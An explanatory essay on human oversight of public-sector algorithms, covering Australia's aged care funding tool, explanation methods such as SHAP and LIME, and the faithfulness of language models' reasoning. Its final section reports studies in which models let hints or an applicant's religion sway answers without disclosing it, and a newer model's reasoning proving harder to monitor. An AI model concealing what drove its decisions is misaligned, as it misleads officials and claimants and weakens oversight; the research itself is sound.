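The number of overrides is of little help in judging any of this. In the first example, reviewers overturn 39 outputs in 1,000, and only 20 of those changes are improvements, although the total might look like healthy scrutiny. To estimate c and w, someone has to establish the right answer independently in a sample of cases, including cases where the official agreed with the tool.

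The formula counts all errors equally, which may not match the public aim. If the 20 corrected errors were wrongful refusals of care and the 19 new ones were slightly generous awards, the review would be well worth doing. The formula also assumes that the official replaces the output directly. If they can only send a doubtful case to a specialist, doubting a correct output delays the case but need not lead to a wrong decision.

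### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that the approach is misguided. He reads the research as showing that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He concludes that the policies fail to protect people and legitimise flawed or controversial tools, because an authority can answer any objection by saying that a human makes the final decision. They also let agencies and vendors pass the blame for a tool's faults to the front-line official.

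Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It would then have to let the public review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

The Allegheny study shows that officials can sometimes recognise bad outputs. This refutes the claim that oversight never works, but it does little to weaken Green's proposal, because a county could present such evidence in favour of oversight for the kinds of error the study covered.

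Besides catching errors, officials can respond to cases the rules did not anticipate. People who write rules cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so the law often gives officials discretion. Even a reviewer who hardly changes the average error rate may be the only person able to deal with an applicant whose situation fits none of the fields on the form.

Whether oversight rules do harm overall depends largely on what the authority would have done without them. If it would have adopted the tool anyway, even a weak reviewer is a small gain. If parliament or the public accepted the tool only because they were promised a human reviewer, a weak reviewer may leave people worse off. The second case seems most worrying when the reviewer has no power to change the result.

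### How Australia's aged care tool sets funding

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, still uses human assessors but does not let them override its algorithms. The programme pays for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that older people can remain at home. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages in June 2026 and over 106,000 others were waiting for their approved level of help.

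An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a structured digital assessment of physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that two algorithms then use the answers. One assigns a funding classification, and the other assigns a priority category, which affects how long the applicant waits.

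The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an error of one level in either direction changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

*Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool as "a rules-based algorithm to classify older people into different funding levels". The tool has therefore been opaque to applicants mainly because the department did not adequately explain the rules. Publishing them could remedy this.

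Publishing the rules would not show whether they are right. The Hindustan Times article argues that the best way to develop such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they need, and then check whether the services they receive lead to good outcomes. It found no public evidence that the government did this. Instead, experts used a person's answers to estimate how much support that person would need, and the article warns that the algorithm may give systematically less funding than experts would.

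The IAT also combines 11 validated tools, each with its own error rate, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that these errors compound. If each tool had an independent 5% chance of scoring a person wrongly, about 43% of people would have at least one wrong score (1 − 0.95¹¹). But many of those errors would be too small to change the funding level, and some would cancel out, so the share of people on the wrong level could be much lower.

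### How assessors lost the override

According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the health department told a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well before the programme began. The inquiry also heard that the change took effect on 1 November 2025 under the new Aged Care Act. The Hindustan Times article says the government acted against expert advice. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

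The official who signs a Support at Home decision has the legal power to set a person's classification level but cannot choose a different level from the one the algorithm produces. According to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), "assessment delegates" approve access to services under section 65 of the Act and decide the classification level under section 78. They must decide the level by the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, which for Support at Home means using the algorithm.

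Even the legal basis for the ban on overrides was hard to find. In a March speech, Scarr (2026, *Senate Speech*) traced the ban to page 37 of a user guide for assessors. The guide cites rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which does not mention overrides. Scarr, who sits on the committee that examined those rules, said nobody had suggested to the committee that such a ban would follow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal government bodies, later concluded that the current law gives assessors no authority to replace the results. The two positions are compatible, because a law that prescribes how to reach a decision can rule out overrides without mentioning them.

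Senator David Pocock asked the department what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it did not use their qualitative input. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) notes that their judgement still affects the result through the information they collect, and that they help prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits set by the algorithm.

### Requests for review

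By April 2026, about 800 older people had asked for a review of their assessment. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the aged care system, reported that requests for information and advocacy had risen 50% over three months. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a release from the Nationals, an opposition party, said review requests had risen nearly sixfold in a year.

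These figures show growing discontent, but not how often the tool is wrong. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At a similar pace, it would have completed about 90,000 in the five or six months before April, and fewer than 1% of people would have asked for a review. Most people may have been satisfied, but many who received the wrong level may never have complained, because applicants often do not know the scoring behind their level and may find the appeal process cumbersome and stressful.

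SocialMag describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs. An assessor who could see that she would deteriorate in that time had no power to change her priority.

### The argument from consistency

The department defends standardisation by arguing that aged care funding is limited and that a common method distributes it consistently and equitably. This argument is serious because, if assessors can raise a person's level, applicants with articulate relatives or a sympathetic assessor may get more than others with the same needs. Other people may then wait longer, since the budget is limited. The evidence on selective adherence suggests that assessors' corrections could also follow stereotypes, in which case overrides would make the system less fair.

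However, the argument is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm guarantees the same result only for the same answers. Two assessors might record the same woman's memory problems differently, and the tool could then produce different results for her. An assessor who expects the funding to be too low can also describe her needs as more severe. This would in effect override the algorithm without leaving a record for managers to review. A formal override with written reasons would at least show the department where its assessors disagree with its rules.

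Applying rules consistently does not help if the rules are wrong. The Hindustan Times article warns that the tool's rules may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs. If they do, people with those needs across the country would consistently get too little support.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced his investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. In his report, published on 26 October, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and, according to Orange City Life, that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also doubted that the department understood key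 parts of the legal framework it had created.

Anderson did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, and he did not work out how many people got a wrong one. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, but without a measured error rate, his statement cannot show how common such outcomes are. His findings about law, transparency and administration do not depend on the error rate.

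Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box" because the public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated system that miscalculated welfare debts. One was to provide a route to review, plain-language explanations and public access to business rules and algorithms. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

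The department cited 22,000 live trials of IAT questions in 2023 and said the assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the classification algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Nationals' release says officials told a Senate hearing that the current algorithm had not been trialled live before it was introduced. Both accounts can be true, because the department may have tested the questions thoroughly without testing the rules that now use the answers to determine funding.

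According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, Anderson also found that the department had not enforced the quality-control requirements in its contracts with assessment providers or verified that all assessors had the mandatory clinical qualifications. This weakens the consistency argument, which requires assessors to record similar needs in similar ways. It also complicates the case for an override, because an assessor without clinical training may be a poor judge of when the algorithm is clinically wrong.

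The central one of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

### What the government and the Senate did

In June 2026, before the report appeared, the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill in the Senate to restore the override, which would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) called the bill a potentially consequential reversal of the government's reforms. According to the Aged Care Guide, the bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the result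 was wrong.

The Senate had passed the bill by early July, although the governing Labor party opposed it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism. The bill had evidently not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no power to replace a result.

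The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, 14 months after the programme began. If assessors think a decision is wrong, they could refer it to the department but could not correct it themselves. This would keep decisions more consistent than an open override would, because a central team could apply one standard to every referral. But it would also add another wait, and an assessor with a full caseload may refer only the most extreme cases. Anderson doubted it would be enough.

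The department only "noted" his recommendation to change the law and pointed to this narrower route. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, said the government would consider the report carefully. They have commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms. The government plans to publish the review and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

In November, a Senate committee's interim report on Support at Home made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the algorithms during an assessment. Senators argued that the two algorithms frequently underassess people's needs. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, points out that an override would not repair the scoring that causes the errors. It would help only the applicants whose assessors notice that the level is wrong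 and are willing to change it.

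## Explaining the output of rules and scoring models

Some models need no separate explanation, because people can read how they turn facts into a score. For the others, developers use methods that estimate afterwards which facts most affected the score. These methods help find faults in a model, but two of them can produce different explanations of the same score that are both correct. This makes them an awkward basis for telling a claimant why an authority singled her out.

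### Models that people can read

A points table adds or subtracts points for facts about a case. A decision tree is a short series of questions, each depending on the last answer, and a rule list is a series of if-then rules, checked in order until one applies. An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each fact and adds up the results. The rules in Australia's aged care tool are readable in the same way.

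Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. One of her examples is a points table for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Its five lines are all about age and earlier arrests. For example, being between 18 and 24 on release adds a point, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. An algorithm chose the lines and points from data, but a judge could work out the risk on paper.

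Algorithms of this kind look for the model that makes the following sum as small as possible:

error on past cases + λ × size of the model

Size is the number of conditions or terms, and λ is the penalty for each one. If error means the share of cases the model gets wrong and λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a condition only when this cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are so many possible models. Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing, analyst time and subject knowledge, but considers this a small burden compared with the consequences of a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

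### Rudin's argument

Rudin's main concern is whether explanations are faithful to the model they describe. An explanation of an unreadable model is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the approximation were perfect, the authority could use it and discard the original. The approximation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether a given claimant's case is one of them.

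An imitation can also reproduce a model's results using factors the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could reproduce the scores from race even if COMPAS never used race.

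Officials also have to combine a score with what they know about the person. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. They would see the omission if they could read the model. Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

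### What readability costs in accuracy

A less accurate score also harms people, so the argument for readable models depends on how much accuracy they lose. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful recorded facts such as age or number of earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and earlier offences performed about as well as COMPAS. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build an unreadable model and then explain it. One entry used a readable model instead, which performed just as well and won a prize.

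Rudin helped develop both of those readable models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained four models on two datasets to study explanations, and their paper, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, incidentally provides a separate comparison.

| Accuracy on test cases | COMPAS data | German credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
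| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the readable model, comes within a percentage point of the best result on both datasets. But the German test set had only 200 cases, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. In the COMPAS data, the models predicted COMPAS's own risk rating, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would predict reoffending.

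Rudin hypothesizes that such ties occur because limited data usually fit many different models about equally well, and a larger set of good models is more likely to contain a readable one. This doesn't guarantee that a readable model will perform as well for any particular benefit or service, so someone has to build both kinds of model and compare them.

Rudin's case is weakest for photographs, speech and free text, where simple models struggle, as Rystrøm and colleagues note. She answers with an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of earlier ones, and is about as accurate as an ordinary neural network. This is a real gain, but a person who can see that one bird's throat resembles another's still cannot recompute the score.

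Authorities may also worry that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so a person who raises her credit score has also become more creditworthy. This argument is weaker for fraud detection, because a dishonest claimant who learns which answers trigger an investigation can change those answers without changing their behaviour.

Rudin proposes banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require any organisation that introduces an unreadable model to report the accuracy of readable ones. The weaker rule seems hard to oppose, since it would take an authority little effort and would show how much accuracy, if any, it gains by giving up readability.

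### A score with two risk factors

Suppose a benefits authority scores claims for the risk of error with this formula:

score = 20A + 10B + 30AB

A is 1 if the claimant has an irregular income, B is 1 if she has moved recently, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term adds 30 points only when both are 1.

| | No recent move | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| Regular income | 0 | 10 |
| Irregular income | 20 | 60 |

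The claimant scores 60 because she has an irregular income and has moved. Half of those points come from the combination of the two facts, so there is no single answer to how many come from her irregular income, even though few models are easier to read than this one. Methods for explaining unreadable models face the same difficulty, usually with many more facts and no visible formula.

### Shapley values

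The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used it to create SHAP, a popular method for explaining models. The calculation starts from a comparison person and switches that person's facts to the claimant's, one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each fact.

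Take a comparison person with neither risk factor. If income switches first, it adds 20 points and the move then adds 40. In the other order, the move adds 10 and income adds 50. Irregular income therefore contributes (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points and the move (40 + 10)/2 = 25, which together make 60. For any number of facts n, the contribution of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

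S is a group of facts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of facts in it, and the sum runs over every such group. The term v(S) is the score when the facts in S have the claimant's values and the rest have the comparison person's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so software usually uses a sample of them.

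Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and a starting value, a missing fact must contribute nothing, and a fact's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the fact matters more. These conditions don't determine whom to compare the claimant with.

If we compare her with someone who also has an irregular income but has not moved, income contributes 0, because both have irregular incomes, and the move contributes the whole difference of 40 points. The main reason has changed, although the claimant, the model and the score are the same. If the comparison group mixes such people with people who have neither factor, the move becomes the main reason once more than a fifth of the group have irregular incomes.

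Many versions start from the average score of all cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no one with that score. If the four types of claimant in the table were equally common, the average would be 22.5, a score none of them can have. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes the usual choice of comparison group as "arbitrary". An authority could choose a more suitable group. If a claimant wants to know why she is under investigation when others are not, the authority should compare her with people it did not investigate.

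The way a method fills in missing facts can also hide discrimination. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes an invented hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. For a male applicant who lifted well, SHAP as originally defined gave sex and lifting equal contributions of 0.05. Because every good lifter in the data was a man, SHAP attributed part of the recommendation to lifting, even though the model ignored it. A variant that breaks the link between lifting and sex gave 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. An auditor who saw only the first result would badly underestimate the discrimination.

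### Local linear approximation

A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but fairly simple in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built the method LIME on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the case, each with some of its facts removed.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
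3. It gives the copies closest to the original the most weight.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum of a few facts to the scores, and reports the weights as the explanation.

Apart from a limit on the number of facts, the fitting step minimises:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

Here f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple sum's estimate of it, and π(z) is the weight for closeness.

In the worked example, only four copies are possible. If each appears once with equal weight, the best fit gives irregular income 35 points and the move 25, the same as the first Shapley calculation. If each removed fact halves a copy's weight, the values are 40 and 30. As the weight concentrates on the closest copies, the values approach 50 and 40, the points the claimant would lose if only that factor were removed. These add up to 90, more than her whole score, because both include the 30 points for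 the combination.

Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for setting these weights by rule of thumb, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves further sources of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple sum if the score changes abruptly even near the case. They suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user. The equal-weight fit, for example, puts the claimant's score at 52.5 instead of 60.

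### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the facts that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. To find such an explanation, software looks for a small change that moves the output across the cut-off while the other facts stay the same.

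Suppose the benefits authority investigates anyone who scores 50 or more. The claimant would have scored 10 with a regular income, or 20 without the recent move. She would not have been investigated in either case, so two different counterfactual explanations are true. Anyone able to run the model can check both exactly, so they are an exception to Rudin's rule that explanations must sometimes be wrong.

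They can still mislead by omission. If a letter mentions only her income, the claimant may think the move made no difference. If the authority recorded the move by mistake, the letter omits her best ground for a challenge.

Choosing the smallest change doesn't solve this, because a steadier income and a house move can't be measured on a common scale. Rudin objects that the easiest change depends on the person's circumstances, which the authority seldom knows. Wachter and colleagues say that several varied counterfactuals will often be more helpful than one. For benefits, ease of change is often irrelevant. The claimant cannot undo her move, and the authority should not ask her to. She needs to know which recorded facts the result depended on, so that she can correct them or argue that they should not count.

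An authority can give counterfactuals while keeping the model secret. Wachter and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the claimant cannot learn from either counterfactual that the combination added 30 points, or how the model treats anyone else.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four that measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. One of their measures is the overlap between the k most important facts in two explanations:

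agreement = number of facts in both lists / k

Stricter measures also require the facts to have the same rank or push the score in the same direction.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in broadly opposite orders. The methods agreed more often on which five facts mattered most, but the data contained only seven facts, so any two such lists share at least three. The methods disagreed more for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position. But for images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed.

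These figures do not show how often an explanation was wrong. In the worked example, the pairs 35 and 25, 0 and 40, and 50 and 40 are all correct, but each answers a different question. Users can easily miss the difference because the software labels every pair as the importance of each fact.

Few users have a sound way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. In a separate survey, 14 people had encountered the problem at work. Twelve of them relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve it, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The samples were small, and the interviewees all worked for US companies, so specialists in government may do better or worse.

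When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Intuition is a bad criterion for an audit, since the most valuable finding is a fault that nobody expected. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users the choice, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

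### Whether explanations help people find errors

At best, an explanation exposes a fault that accuracy figures do not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of test cases right. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. In further experiments, people without expertise used LIME to pick which of two models would work better on new material.

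Krishna and colleagues cite two less encouraging studies. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that supposedly readable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists did not understand explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models.

Some of the difference may be due to how obvious the fault is. "Posting" is plainly a silly reason to call a text atheist, but a caseworker who reads that irregular income contributed 35 points cannot tell whether 35 is too many. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so an authority that buys a model should not rely on the vendor's explanations alone.

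### Debugging, notice and appeal

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers propose most explanation methods without a clear use or user in mind. A method that works well for a developer can be unsuitable for a claimant.

Shapley values and LIME are best suited to debugging. A developer can run them on thousands of cases, try several comparison groups and test any suspicion by changing the input. If an explanation is wrong, it wastes a few hours of the developer's time but doesn't deprive anyone of a benefit. But finding no problems with these methods does not prove that the model has none, as the hiring example shows.

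Counterfactuals work better for notifying the person affected, provided the authority gives all the important ones. The letter in the worked example could read: "Our records show that you have an irregular income and that you moved recently. We would not have selected your claim if either had been untrue." A readable model can support such a letter even when the model is very long. Rudin describes models with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal, so an applicant needs to see only the rule that applied to her. Shapley values would be risky in such a letter because few claimants would know to ask about the comparison group.

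None of the after-the-fact methods provides enough for an appeal. The claimant can use the two counterfactuals to dispute the facts on record. If she also had the formula, she could ask why an irregular income and a move together should add 30 points beyond what each adds alone, and the authority would have to defend that number. If nobody can read the model, the appeal body would at least need the data the authority entered and the ability to rerun the model with corrections. Even the full formula would not show whether the authority chose the right outcome for the score to predict.

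## Explaining the output of language models

A scoring model's inputs are named facts, so a developer can at least ask how many points each fact contributed. A language model takes in text and generates each token by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. This uses billions of weights, none of which represents a fact such as an arrest or a date of arrival. A one-page summary takes several hundred of these calculations, and the process does not produce a list of weighted factors that an authority could disclose.

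Shapley values are difficult to apply to a language model's summary of an interview. Developers could remove passages from the transcript and record how the summary changes, but calculating Shapley values requires a numerical output. Developers would therefore first have to choose something to measure, such as the probability of one particular sentence, and the result would explain only that sentence.

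An official can also ask the model for its reasons. The model then continues a text that now contains its own answer and the official's question:

P(explanation | prompt, answer, question)

When a language model is asked to explain its answer, it generates the explanation by the same procedure that produced the answer. The explanation may be correct, because the model processes the original prompt again and the same passages may affect both texts. But no step compares the explanation with the calculation that produced the answer.

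*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an example in which researchers looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a kind of lookup table for numbers of about that size with a separate addition. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it generated a description of the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

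### Chain of thought and how to test it

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Users can ask for one with an instruction such as "think step by step", and developers train reasoning models to produce one by default. It often makes answers to hard problems more accurate, because the model uses the steps it has already written to compute what comes next. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards, but it may not have done so in a particular case.

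Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. Nobody can tell this from the text alone, so researchers test one factor at a time. They run the model on an input, change one thing in the input and run it again. If the answer changes, they check whether the written reasoning mentions what they changed. Over many cases, this gives a rate:

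mention rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cause / all changed answers

Suppose a tool recommends whether to grant hardship payments. Testers add one line to a claimant's file: "A colleague thinks this claim is exaggerated." The recommendation switches from grant to refuse, but the written reasoning mentions only the claimant's savings. An official who read it would wrongly believe that the savings were the reason for the refusal.

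Testers can also start from the model's reasoning, as *Position* (2026) proposes. If the reasoning includes the savings as a decisive factor, they change the savings and check whether the recommendation changes too. This test reveals stated reasons that had no effect, while adding a hint reveals influences missing from the reasoning, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### What the hint experiments found

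In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always the same option, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option even when it was wrong. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 leading models in December 2025 with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer.

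| | Models | Cases counted | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | Hint changed the answer | 25%, 39% |
| Young | 12 models with public weights | Hint changed the answer | 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model |
| Mehta | 11 leading models | All trials with a hint | 20.7% overall |

Mehta's rate includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had less reason to mention it, so it is not comparable with the others. Even for one model, the rate depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study, 32% in Mehta's, and 59% in another study cited by Barez and colleagues. In an earlier paper, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An authority can therefore learn very little from a single faithfulness rate advertised by a vendor unless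 the vendor also describes the test.

Reasoning models produce a thinking text and then an answer text, and officials often see only the answer. In Young's keyword count, about 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answer texts. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that answer texts are usually much shorter and leave out most of the thinking text. Either way, an authority that stores only the answers discards much of the evidence about what influenced them.

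Hints that state a user's opinion are a realistic danger in casework. For example, an official might write that a claim looks weak and then ask the model for a summary. In Mehta's trials, models chose the wrong answer attributed to the user 45.5% of the time.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints. Ordering them to report hints raised the rate to 100% in Mehta's main experiment, but the models also reported hints in 68.2% of responses to questions that had none, and accuracy fell by 15.9 points. Some of those false reports may be counting errors, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted a response that correctly said there was no hint.

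### Decisions about people

Exam questions are a long way from casework. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, came closer by having seven models decide on loan applications, job candidates and university admissions. They wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and measured the effect of that feature as:

Δ = approval rate with the feature − approval rate without it

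They then looked at the pairs in which the decision differed. If the reasoning cited the feature in no more than 30% of those pairs, they counted the feature as an undisclosed influence.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decisions differed. Three of the seven models tested also favoured loan applicants with better English, by 2 to 5 percentage points, without disclosing it.

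A difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about 93 extra approvals in 2,500. Because this is an average, it cannot show that religion decided a particular application. A model that selects its tokens partly at random can decide the same file differently on two runs, so to test a single application, testers would have to run both versions of the file many times. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that their software may have changed more than the intended feature in some pairs, and that an undisclosed influence can be legitimate. However, their method does not require access to the model's internals, so an authority could use it on a tool it has bought.

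If a model's written reasoning explained its decisions, opposite decisions should come with clearly different reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 factual questions and eight models. Each model received a document containing a false answer, with varying instructions about how much to rely on it. In 71 pairs of responses, the same model accepted the false answer in one response and rejected it in the other. The two texts in each of these pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

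In one pair, the false document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses said that he was a Japanese astronomer who had co-discovered a comet and taught the guitar. One response then allowed that a politician might have the same name, while the other dismissed the idea.

This is weaker evidence than the similarity figures suggest, because two judges who disagree about a case also recite the same facts, and texts on the same subject score higher on the measure. A comparison limited to the sentences that connect the facts to the conclusion would be more informative. There were also only 3 to 13 pairs per model. GPT-4o was a clear exception, because its reasoning changed when its answer did. Still, an official who finds the recited facts accurate has learned little about why the model chose one answer over the other.

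### Explanation and monitoring

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it by other means. One reason they give is that a model can compute along several routes at once, while a text can present only one sequence of steps. In one experiment they cite, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12, so the step, though true, had little effect on the answer. Models also make mistakes in the text and correct them without noting the correction. In one example, a model calculated one side of a triangle as 16 and then used the correct value of 13, so a reader who followed the written steps would not arrive at the model's answer.

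Defenders of chain of thought reply that monitoring requires much less than explanation, because the text only has to reveal some signs of misconduct, not give a complete account of the reasoning. On hard problems, the model may also be unable to reach the answer without writing the steps down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) shows how to test whether an answer depends on the written steps by altering one of them. In a sum about apples, the testers change "buys 3 more" to "buys 7 more", so that the written total becomes 12 instead of 8. If the model continues with 12, its answer depends on the altered step, whereas continuing with 8 shows that the step did not affect the answer.

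Barez and colleagues accept much of this reply and recommend that people keep using chain of thought for monitoring. Chain of thought is less helpful to a claimant, who needs a correct account of one case, than to a monitor, who reads thousands of cases and can miss some. A capable model can also probably often produce summaries and routine recommendations without written steps, so the steps are less likely to determine the result. The value of monitoring is not guaranteed to last either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

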